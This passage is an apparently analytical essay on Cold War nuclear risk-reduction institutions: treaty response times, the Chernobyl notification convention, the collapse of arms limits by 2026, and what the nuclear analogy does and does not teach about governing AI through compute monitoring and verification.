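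Economic decline is a better explanation, but only a partial one. In 1980 and 1981 the Politburo ruled out sending troops to suppress the Solidarity movement in Poland, partly because it could not afford another intervention. In 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders on keeping military spending under control. So the Soviet Union was already limiting its ambitions before Gorbachev, but this did not make nuclear war less likely, since the most dangerous moment came in 1983. A government that thinks it is falling behind may become more afraid of attack even as it avoids new commitments.

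Soviet nuclear policy changed quickly after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. The testing moratorium came within five months, and by the end of 1987 he had accepted foreign inspectors and signed the INF Treaty. In other respects he began as a fairly traditional leader. He raised military spending in the plan for 1986 to 1990, tried to win the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and sent more arms to allies in the developing world. Brooks and Wohlforth date the radical turn in his foreign policy to 1988, when the budget deficit had reached 8.8 percent of national output, up from 2.4 percent in 1986. That December he announced a cut of half a million troops.

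The order of events suggests that the two stages had different causes. The early nuclear measures came before the worst of the economic crisis, and the new thinking seems to explain them better. The wider retreat followed the economic decline more closely. Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly answer that by 1986 Gorbachev already wanted to avoid an expensive new arms race, as he told the Politburo that year. But letting foreign seismologists and inspectors into the country saved little or nothing directly, and it broke with the secrecy that earlier leaders had kept up while the economy declined.

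### Luck

In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argued that good management cannot explain every escape from nuclear war. He defines luck as cases where disaster did not happen even though the controls meant to prevent it had failed or played no part. The wind direction during the 1980 Grand Forks fire is a clear example.

Luck may explain why there was no nuclear war while the danger was high, but it cannot explain why two governments began to agree with each other, which is the question the other accounts address. It also cannot explain the timing, since a lucky escape can happen in any year.

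Some of the usual examples of luck were only partly luck. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm, and another officer might not have, but the Soviet Union had put a trained person there to judge such signals. General Perroots advised against an American alert in 1983 without knowing how far the Soviet one had gone. He showed good judgement and was also lucky that the missing information did not prove him wrong.

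It is hard to test whether luck or safeguards prevented disaster, because we do not know how often these situations would end badly if we could repeat them. Pelopidas is persuasive on his main concern, that officials who mistake luck for control will become overconfident. For example, if a safety review treated the Grand Forks fire as a success, officials would leave the same missiles on the runway.

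### Gray's paradox

If better relations came before the agreements, the agreements may not have been needed. The strategist Colin Gray, who had advised the Reagan administration on arms control, made this a general argument in *House of Cards* (1992). Governments need arms control when they might go to war, he argued, but the hostility that makes war likely also prevents them from agreeing on anything important. By the time relations are good enough for an agreement, war is unlikely and the agreement is unnecessary.

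START fits his argument well. Negotiations began in 1982 and ended in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, also fits well. Its location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but Soviet officials admitted the violation and started tearing the radar down only in 1989, when relations were already much better.

However, hostility does not always make agreement harder, because a frightening crisis can increase both the need for an agreement and the willingness to make one. Washington and Moscow were still bitter rivals when they agreed on the hotline, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and when they banned all but underground nuclear tests in August 1963. Gray's defenders can reply that the test ban was easy to agree on because both countries could go on testing underground, which they did.

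The paradox also applies much better to deliberate war than to inadvertent war. Two governments that distrust each other can both want to avoid a collision at sea or a misread missile test, which is why the yearly naval meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and the risk reduction centers continued after the invasion of Ukraine. But these measures do not limit weapons, and Gray was mainly attacking agreements that do.

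The best reply in defense of weapons limits is that governments can sign an agreement while relations are good and benefit from it when they are bad. The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped strategic missiles and bombers, but the Senate never approved it. Reagan had condemned it as "appeasement", yet he observed its limits through the worst years of the early 1980s and abandoned them only in late 1986. Its ceilings were high, so compliance required fairly little restraint, but each side could plan on the other not building far beyond them.

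New START is a harder test. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, when they were deliberately trying to improve relations, but it kept working for years after relations turned hostile. Both countries met its limits in 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, and inspections continued until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026.

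The INF Treaty is the strongest counterexample to Gray's argument, because Gray treats relations as either hopeless or safe. When the two sides signed it in December 1987, relations had improved enough to make the treaty attainable, but there was still enough danger to make it useful. Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan, large armies faced each other in Germany, and Gorbachev had not yet begun the wider retreat of 1988. Missiles that could arrive in about ten minutes were still a threat.

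Gray is still right that governments rarely negotiate deep cuts when relations are at their worst, and that old agreements weaken if relations stay bad for long. Bad relations can disrupt even simple contacts. The Hoover Institution reports that talks between the American and Russian militaries had contributed to stability through decades of better and worse relations, but that Congress largely cut them off to punish Russia. A government may give up a useful channel because its voters see talking to an enemy as a reward.

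### Relations, agreements and effects

Part of the dispute disappears once we separate three questions: why relations improved, why the governments reached particular agreements, and what effects those agreements had.

Soviet economic decline and Gorbachev's ideas best explain why relations improved, though Reagan's willingness to respond was also important. Particular agreements had more specific causes. The INF Treaty owed much to the Pershing II deployment, while contacts between scientists led to seismometers being installed around the Soviet test site. The launch notification agreement required little more than taking an uncontroversial idea out of a stalled treaty.

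A treaty's effects do not depend on why governments signed it. If Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty only to save money, it would still have removed missiles that left leaders very little time to check a warning. Similarly, START could still be useful even if better relations made it possible. After the Soviet Union broke up, START inspections let American officials see what was happening to weapons that a weak new government had inherited.

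The historian Jeremi Suri also divides the end of the Cold War into stages: a crisis, a set of choices that made later changes possible, and a transformation of world politics. He stresses that most of the people who made those choices did not foresee the results. NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles, for example, led to dangerous confrontation in 1983 and to a ban on such missiles four years later.

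The three questions are difficult to separate because agreements can themselves improve relations. Officials who have watched the other side destroy its missiles have more reason to believe its next promise. Soviet willingness to admit inspectors in 1986 probably made the INF Treaty easier to negotiate, and the INF inspections gave both sides practice for START. The available evidence cannot settle how much of the thaw came from this growing experience and how much would have happened without it.

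## How long the institutions took to build, and how long they lasted

A risk reduction measure protects nobody until it is working, so the table gives each institution's response time, measured from a warning event or first proposal to the start of operation. Most entries are American or Soviet-American measures. The table also includes the accident convention that followed Chernobyl and one non-nuclear comparison, the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

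| Institution | Warning event or first proposal | Agreement | Start of operation | Response time | End or present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 initiatives | Failed Soviet coup, August 1991 | Two speeches, September and October 1991 | Autumn 1991 | About 2 months | Never verified; weakening since 2023 |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months | In force, 136 parties |
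| Hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 | 10 months | Still runs |
| Risk reduction centers | Senate group's proposal, 1983 | September 1987 | April 1988 | About 5 years | Still run |
| INF Treaty | Reagan's proposal, November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years | United States left, August 2019 |
| START I | Talks open, June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ years | Expired, December 2009 |
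| Ozone agreements | Scientific hypothesis, 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 14½ years | In force, universal membership |
| Making older US warheads safe | Sandia's written warning, November 1974 | None needed | June 1990, when the SRAM-A missile came off alert | 15½ years | Missile retired |

The table leaves out projects that failed, so it makes governments look faster than they were. For example, the United States and Russia twice agreed to share warning data after the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, but the joint centre they planned never opened.

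### Where to start the clock

How long the risk reduction centers took to build depends on the starting point. They opened on 1 April 1988. That was 25 and a half years after the Cuban missile crisis, which showed how easily the two governments could misread each other. It was about five years after the Senate working group's 1983 report, and two years and four months after the Geneva summit of November 1985, when both leaders asked experts to study the idea.

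The count from 1962 shows how long both countries went without a permanent office of this kind, but it is an unfair measure of their delay because it includes years before anyone had designed one. The count from 1985 shows how fast officials worked once their leaders had given permission. It leaves out the two years, including the autumn of 1983, when Washington had a detailed proposal but no negotiations took place. The earlier starting points are better for judging how long people remain exposed to a danger.

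The same problem affects the rest of the table. The three fastest entries are counted from a shock, while the others are counted from a proposal or a scientific warning. Counting from a shock leaves out the years when the danger was already known, which explains some of their apparent speed. The hotline took ten months from the crisis but about five years from the first suggestion in 1958. Many people had worried about short-range nuclear weapons long before the Soviet coup of 1991.

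### What a delay costs

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is p and a delay lasts L years, the chance of at least one war during the delay is 1 − (1 − p)^L. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of war during the five-year wait for the risk reduction centers is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 percent.

If the yearly risk was 1 percent, the risk over the five-year wait was about 4.9 percent. The delay added only part of that, because the centers would not have removed all the risk. If they had cut the yearly risk by a tenth, to 0.9 percent, the five-year risk would have been 1 − 0.991^5, or about 4.4 percent. The delay would then have added about half a percentage point, or one chance in 200. For a measure that would have halved the yearly risk, a five-year delay would have added about 2.4 points. Nobody knows the true size of these reductions, but the comparison shows why it matters more to hurry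 with an effective measure than with a weak one.

The risk also varies from year to year. If it was 3 percent in 1983, 1 percent in each of the next two years and half a percent in 1986 and 1987, the total would be 5.9 percent, about half of it from 1983. Even if the centers had opened twelve months after the senators proposed them, they would have missed the worst of the danger, and only an institution that already existed could have helped during Able Archer.

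### Five months after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected unusually high radiation, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, according to The Option Space, an online publication about AI and geopolitics. By then the fallout had crossed several borders.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, took charge of the response. Its board decided on 21 May to call a meeting of experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries began work on 21 July and by 15 August had agreed on two draft conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The member states adopted both on 26 September, and the United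 States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, as the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported.

The notification convention works much like the agreements on missile launches. A country whose accident may send significant radiation across a border must tell the countries at risk "forthwith" what happened, when and where. It must then supply whatever it knows about the amount released, the weather and its own protective measures. Each member names a contact point available at all times.

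The drafters based the convention on guidelines for reporting accidents that the IAEA had published in 1984 and that Soviet officials had helped to write. An IAEA collection of the negotiating documents includes working drafts of both conventions and earlier guidelines.

They also made it easy for the convention to take effect. Only three countries had to consent, and a government could do so by signing, without a later vote in parliament. Three did so on the first day, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), so the convention entered into force thirty days later, on 27 October. Others could join when ready, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

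Agreeing on the convention quickly meant leaving out provisions that some governments wanted. Several wanted it to cover accidents with nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands wanted countries to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, whether or not radiation was likely to cross a border. The conference referred all such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The five countries with declared nuclear weapons separately promised to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today."

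It is uncertain whether the convention would have made Moscow report Chernobyl sooner. The head of the Soviet delegation said officials were slow to report because they did not at first understand the accident's scale or realise that fallout would leave the country. If so, a legal duty to report would have changed little, because the officials did not know they had anything to report. But most outsiders suspected concealment, and a government that wants to hide an accident has less excuse for silence once it has accepted a clear obligation to report.

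### Why some responses were fast

In the fastest cases, a shock had drawn leaders' attention, the task was narrow, somebody had already worked on a draft, and the agreement did not have to wait for a vote in the US Senate. Most also involved only two governments. There are too few cases to measure how much each condition contributed, but the exceptions offer some evidence.

The subject of an agreement probably affected how long it took to negotiate more than the number of governments did. Experts from 62 countries drafted the Chernobyl conventions in less than four weeks, while two governments spent nine years on START. Reporting an accident takes nothing away from the country that does it. Warhead limits affect what a country can do in a war, so both sides had reason to fight over every number and counting rule in START.

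An existing draft helped even without a shock. No crisis had made missile tests more urgent before the launch notification agreement of 1988, but it took less than a month because its text came out of the unfinished START negotiations. The main exception is the 1991 initiatives, which had no draft treaty behind them. The two presidents didn't need one because each was giving orders to his own forces.

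The Senate approved the INF Treaty and it entered into force within six months of signature. START took more than three years, mainly because the Soviet Union dissolved and the treaty had to be extended to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

The talks were often short. The delegations met for six days to agree on the risk reduction centers and eighteen to agree on the rules at sea. Most of the delay came earlier, while one government waited for the other to reply or officials waited for a leader to take an interest, so better negotiating methods would have done little to shorten the delay.

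American warhead safety is the hardest case to explain with a simple list of conditions for a fast response. The response took more than fifteen years, even though it involved only one government, required no treaty, and had a proven design by 1977. No accident had produced a nuclear explosion to shock outsiders, and the armed services had reasons to resist, so the design did not help much until someone with authority had a reason to use it.

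### When a shock leads to an agreement

The Option Space compared the international responses to well-known disasters to test the common expectation that a frightening event will prompt governments to act. It concluded that a shock is more likely to lead to an agreement if a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. It draws on the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together for a short time.

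Chernobyl met these conditions unusually well. The IAEA had experts whom both blocs trusted, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so Moscow did not have to decide whether to attend a conference called by a Western government. The radioactive material could be traced to one reactor. By contrast, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 caused an uproar in the United States but released little radiation and harmed no other country. About 140,000 people temporarily left the area, and American regulators changed their rules, but governments signed no treaty.

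Three Mile Island had a delayed effect abroad. By December 1979 the American nuclear industry had set up an institute whose inspectors compared plants and put pressure on poor performers. After Chernobyl, plant operators modeled a world association on it. In 1982 the IAEA also began sending safety teams to countries that asked for them. A warning event may therefore prompt no immediate international response but still leave behind people and procedures that shorten the next one.

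Other shocks led to weaker results:

- The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.
- The Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014 brought calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement.
- COVID-19 did lead to a binding treaty, but governments took more than three years to negotiate it. The United States has not joined, and the rules on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria are unfinished.

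The Option Space attributes the disappointing response to COVID-19 partly to the dispute over the virus's origin and partly to rivalry between the United States and China. This is plausible, but the World Health Organization already existed and the harm was worldwide, so two of the five conditions were not enough on their own. Fukushima has a simpler explanation. Governments had already agreed on notification and assistance after Chernobyl and on a general nuclear safety convention in 1994, so the easiest agreements had already been made.

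The five conditions are useful but easy to fit to a case once we know how it ended. The Option Space says that they overlap and calls its conclusions a rough map. It also uses famous disasters as its cases, and a stricter test would have to include forgotten accidents.

The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, and Matejova (2023), in *Silver Linings*, credits the disaster with helping to produce a convention on liability in 1969 and one on pollution from ships in 1973. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed a law in 1990 that raised penalties and required tankers to have double hulls. The *Argo Merchant* and *Corinthos* spills of the 1970s were also large, but they did not lead Congress to pass a federal oil-spill law. Matejova thinks location made much of the difference, since oil on a famous holiday coast or in an unspoiled Alaskan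 sound upsets people more than oil elsewhere. If she is right, the response to a disaster depends partly on features that have little to do with how dangerous the next one will be.

Two statistical studies differ on whether disasters prompt political action. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* examined votes in Congress soon after five disasters, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez*. On average, representatives were less likely to vote for the bills tied to those disasters. A University of Oregon dissertation, *Political economy of environmental disasters and voluntary approaches in environmental policy*, found that larger oil spills shortened the time countries took to ratify the 1973 pollution convention. Both results can be right, because a disaster may put a new law on the agenda without persuading its opponents, while giving governments a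 reason to approve a treaty that is already written.

### Whether nuclear crises produce arms control

The Cuban missile crisis is the most famous example of a useful shock. The hotline, the partial test ban, a treaty on outer space and the Non-Proliferation Treaty all followed in the years after it. The political scientist Sarah Bidgood has questioned whether the crisis caused them. In a talk at Stanford, *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?* (2024), she reported that the historical evidence does not support the common belief that such crises teach leaders restraint.

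Bidgood (2025), in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, gives more weight to what leaders believed beforehand. In her account, Kennedy had supported arms control long before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the crisis gave him an opportunity to act on his views. A president who thought that only a stronger deterrent could prevent war might respond to the same fright by building more weapons.

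The crisis also made arms control harder at first. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the discovery of the missiles had been "a deep and dangerous shock", and progress was almost impossible for eight months. The test-ban talks were still stuck on verification in the spring of 1963 (Bidgood 2022, *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility*). They moved again only after Kennedy announced in June that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did.

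According to Not Even Past's *Crises as Catalysts*, officials at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already been working on the inspection problem before the crisis, and their proposals became the basis of the August 1963 treaty. Similarly, the IAEA already had guidelines that had not yet been used when the Chernobyl accident happened.

Bidgood's argument is persuasive about the direction of the response but less so about its timing. Kennedy had wanted a test ban since before he took office and did not get one until after the crisis. A leader's beliefs may decide what he does with an opportunity, but he still needs the opportunity. Nuclear crises have also been rare, and it is hard to know what a leader would have done without one.

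The hotline does not fit her account of an eight-month stall. Moscow accepted the American proposal in April 1963, while the test-ban talks were deadlocked. Mistrust after the crisis seems to have delayed a limit on weapons without preventing an agreement on a communications line.

Another obstacle was that some warnings stayed secret for years. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 might have strengthened the case for sharing warning data, but it remained secret until the 1990s. The American president's advisers did not report fully on the Soviet alert during Able Archer until 1990, and their report was classified. By contrast, instruments in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident within two days.

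### Why ozone took thirteen years

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that industrial gases called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The chemical industry successfully opposed regulation for about ten years. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that required cooperation but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 the Montreal Protocol set limits on CFCs.

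The response took two years and four months from the discovery of the ozone hole, but about thirteen years from the hypothesis of ozone depletion. The Option Space argues that the discovery led to action because the preparations were nearly complete. The United Nations Environment Programme had brought the governments together, and the manufacturer DuPont came to support regulation because it had developed substitutes that it expected to sell at a profit. The Reagan administration, which usually disliked regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. The treaty was designed to grow stricter over time, so governments could begin before they agreed on everything.

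The Montreal Protocol worked better than most nuclear agreements. Every country joined, and the world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. One reason is that governments had no need for CFCs once substitutes existed, whereas a government that relies on nuclear weapons to deter an attack has no substitute for them. Delay can still do lasting harm when damage accumulates, as it did with ozone, because CFCs released in the 1970s remained in the atmosphere for decades.

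### How the limits on weapons ended

The main Soviet-American limits on nuclear weapons ended between 2002 and 2026. The first to end was the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences so that neither side could expect to strike and then block the other's retaliation. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed protection against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but never took effect.

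The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned, so inspectors could not help settle the dispute. The United States also disliked being bound by a limit that did not apply to China.

*Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence research institute CSBA, recounts how the first Trump administration took the United States out of the INF Treaty and then the Open Skies Treaty. Open Skies allowed member countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The United States left it in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted some flights, and Russia left a year later.

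By then New START was the only treaty still limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. In early 2021 President Biden agreed to extend it for five years. A critic quoted by CSBA objected that he had extended it "for free" when he could have demanded something in return. The treaty allowed no second extension. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended the exchange of data, though Russia said it still kept to the limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

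The 1991 initiatives had no expiry date but were not binding. In 2023 Russia said it had moved short-range nuclear weapons into Belarus, which had given up the last Soviet ones in the 1990s. That year Congress also told the US Navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, the kind of weapon the elder President Bush had removed from them.

The United States and Russia share responsibility for the breakdown. The United States was the first to leave each of three treaties, while Russia suspended New START and, according to the United States, was the first to break the INF Treaty. In each case, a government had come to value a weapon, or the freedom to build one, more than the limit on its rival.

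### The position in 2026

Russia had offered to keep observing the main New START limits for a time after the treaty expired. The United States did not accept the offer and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

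An earlier gap between treaties lasted from December 2009, when START I expired, to February 2011, when New START took effect. The two governments were negotiating and then approving the replacement during that gap, but in 2026 they had nothing to replace New START with.

The older technical agreements are still working. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the United States and Russia continue to carry out various risk reduction measures from the Cold War. They still have an agreement to announce missile launches, and their risk reduction centers still operate around the clock. According to the Pentagon, Russia used this channel to give brief notice before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The INF Treaty had banned missiles of this class until it ended in 2019.

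### Why the channels outlasted the limits

| Agreement | What it provides | In operation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Messages between leaders | 1963 to present | 63 so far |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Rules for ships and aircraft | 1972 to present | 54 so far |
| Risk reduction centers | Notices | 1988 to present | 38 so far |
| Launch notification | Notice of missile tests | 1988 to present | 38 so far |
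| ABM Treaty | Limit on missile defences | 1972 to 2002 | 30 |
| INF Treaty | Ban on a class of missile | 1988 to 2019 | 31 |
| START I | Limit on strategic weapons | 1994 to 2009 | 15 |
| New START | Limit on strategic weapons | 2011 to 2026 | 15 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 2002 to 2020 (United States) | 19 |

All four of the channels and rules in the table have survived, and all four limits on weapons have ended, but the difference is smaller than it looks. START I and New START had end dates, so both governments had to agree again to keep a limit in place, while the hotline continues unless somebody decides to close it. The ABM and INF treaties, like the hotline, had no end date, and each lasted about thirty years, through several changes of government.

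A more important reason is that governments give up little by keeping a channel open. A government that wants more missiles has to leave a treaty that forbids them, but it loses nothing by still answering a fax or an email. The channels' longevity is therefore good evidence that they harm neither side, but weaker evidence that they prevent wars.

The measures that survived best require each side only to send messages. Those that gave foreigners more access did less well, even when they limited no weapons. The Open Skies Treaty required countries to let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, which military officers dislike. The United States stayed in it for only 19 years, compared with 31 for the INF Treaty, which did limit weapons. The joint warning centre in Moscow, which would have put American and Russian officers in the same room, never opened.

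The American risk reduction center has also become harder to close because it has taken on other work, which would continue even if relations with Moscow broke down completely. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that it exchanges messages with more than 50 international partners under 13 agreements. It has direct links with Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and in 2021 the government renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

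A channel can lose much of its value even while it stays open. In 2022 the center exchanged about 4,950 messages under its five busiest agreements. About 60 percent of those were sent under New START and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, neither of which still operates. The staff can still pass on a warning in minutes, but the two militaries now exchange far less routine information about where their weapons are, so an officer trying to interpret an unusual movement has less to compare it with.

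### A declaration in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's Geneva statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. Their declaration also promised talks on lowering nuclear risks and on stopping more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In the full text published by the Greek news site Newsbomb, the nuclear passage comes after points about United Nations reform, supplies of refined oil and the International Criminal Court.

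The three leaders set no date for the talks and did not mention a treaty to reduce their arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. The 1985 Geneva statement was more specific, because it named particular negotiations Reagan and Gorbachev wanted to move forward. The Shenzhen declaration gives officials a general instruction to talk but no draft to work on.

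The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China agree to announce missile launches to one another. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and Beijing voluntarily told Washington in advance about its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The agreement would be narrow and involve only three governments, much like earlier measures that progressed quickly. China could receive the notices through its own risk reduction center. It has some experience with this kind of exchange, since its 1996 and 1997 agreements with Russia and three Central Asian countries require them to exchange military data yearly and allow inspections near their borders.

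The same authors also propose that all three countries voluntarily keep to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the limit in the expired treaty. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has. But they admit the arrangement could be unstable without inspections. It would also require more of each government than a launch notice does.

China's reluctance is the main obstacle to either idea. China has rejected calls for new commitments to announce launches, and argues that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023 but made little progress, and China later suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

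## What the nuclear comparison can and cannot show about AI

Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow from nuclear history. The peace researcher Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 academic and policy works that draw lessons for AI from it. She sorted them by the problem they address:

- how a dangerous technology begins, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the Second World War
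- rivalry between states, including arms races and deterrence
- international bodies and treaties, such as the IAEA and the INF Treaty
- safety rules within one country, often modelled on the regulation of nuclear power

Some lessons recur across the works. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, so a country should not count on a long lead in AI in which to work on safety undisturbed. After the war the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and governments today would probably reject an AI agreement that froze a rival's lead. Several of the works also recommend monitoring computer chips, because software is hard to inspect.

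Hatz also relays warnings about the method. Nobody can rerun history without a particular treaty, the nuclear age is only one case, and the historical record may be biased. AI is also changing so quickly that the most relevant nuclear parallel may change before researchers finish studying it. She still defends the comparison, partly because a failed policy can serve as a warning and partly because researchers can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

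This defence is only partly convincing. Learning from a failure requires some similarity between the cases, just as learning from a success does. The warning from the Baruch Plan applies only if a government today would react much as Stalin's did. Her selection also favours the analogy, since she left out works that discuss it without studying a nuclear case in enough depth. The works she reviews pay more attention to the 1940s, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) than to hotlines and launch notices, which are closer to what Washington and Beijing are now discussing.

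More than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy compared the two fields at a meeting in Washington on 10 February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) says they found the analogy "informative and incomplete". They doubted that anyone could create an AI version of the IAEA. They also said officials often understand AI models too poorly to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their systems would behave in them. The summary does not name the speakers, so it is better evidence of which points were raised than of how many people agreed with them.

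### Who builds it

Governments developed nuclear weapons and still control all of them, while private companies lead the development of AI. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev could order their own forces to withdraw weapons. A president who wanted an AI company to withdraw a system would need a law, a contract or the company's consent. Several people at the February meeting complained that calls for a new Manhattan Project obscure this difference.

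Private ownership also makes notices harder to send. The Soviet defence ministry could announce a missile test because Soviet forces would carry it out. An AI company may be the first to learn of an accident, and may want to hide it from customers and regulators. But government ownership did not guarantee openness either, since the American armed services withheld accident reports from the engineers at Sandia.

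### What inspectors can see

Inspectors in the 1980s measured physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25 by their neutron signatures. Experts from either side could check the result. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. It is also harder to confirm that a model has been destroyed. A missile cut in half cannot fly again, but a developer that deletes a model may have kept a copy of its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training.

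For this reason, many supporters of AI agreements want to monitor computing power, since data centres and their power supplies are visible from outside. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a demanding example. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips, and would ban undeclared runs above that amount. Companies and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint technical office would compare the records with lists of chips, and could ask for access to a site if it suspected cheating.

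START's rules for counting warheads were a similar shortcut, and by 2009 they gave an American total more than twice the true figure. A limit on computation could also become misleading, because better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist who wrote a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that physics largely determines how much uranium or plutonium is enough for a bomb. The amount of computation that is enough for a dangerous model is much harder to determine.

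Inspections also give each side a chance to spy. In early 1963 Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while Washington was asking for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. He expects the spying problem to be worse with AI, because better tools for analysing the monitoring records would catch more cheating but also reveal more of a rival's secrets. This would make intrusive inspections like those under the INF Treaty harder to agree on, but would have less effect on an exchange of short messages.

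### Whether anyone has seen the danger

Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon would do. People at the February meeting considered the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, but the risks of AI uncertain and still changing. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" and may spread gradually, as electricity did. If he is right, AI diplomacy may lack the kind of shock that led to the hotline and the nuclear accident convention.

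The contrast is weaker for inadvertent nuclear war, which has never happened. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* quotes the Brookings researcher Melanie Sisson, who wrote that there is "no widely accepted analytical means" of estimating how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. The same is true of nuclear war, as Scouras argued, but governments still built safeguards against it.

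### How many governments, and how fast

The most advanced AI comes mainly from the United States and China, so competition in AI resembles the two-sided nuclear rivalry of the 1980s more closely than today's nuclear rivalry does. This should help with an arrangement like the hotline, which needs only two governments. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Beijing wants to discuss AI because it can take part from the beginning, whereas others designed Cold War arms control without it. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, describes the old treaty approach as unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers", but suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects.

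Limits on AI would need more participants. Daley's scheme would depend on other countries that host the chips or rent out computing power. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that many AI technologies are easy to copy once developed. He also notes that governments took about 25 years to negotiate the NPT and bring it into force in 1970.

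Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating. If an AI treaty took as long to negotiate as START, its technical limits could be out of date before anyone signed it. Rapid change is less of a problem for a notification system, because officials can add new kinds of message, as they did at the risk reduction centers. A treaty that grows stricter over time, like the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, would suit AI better than one with fixed limits.

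### A technology that can act

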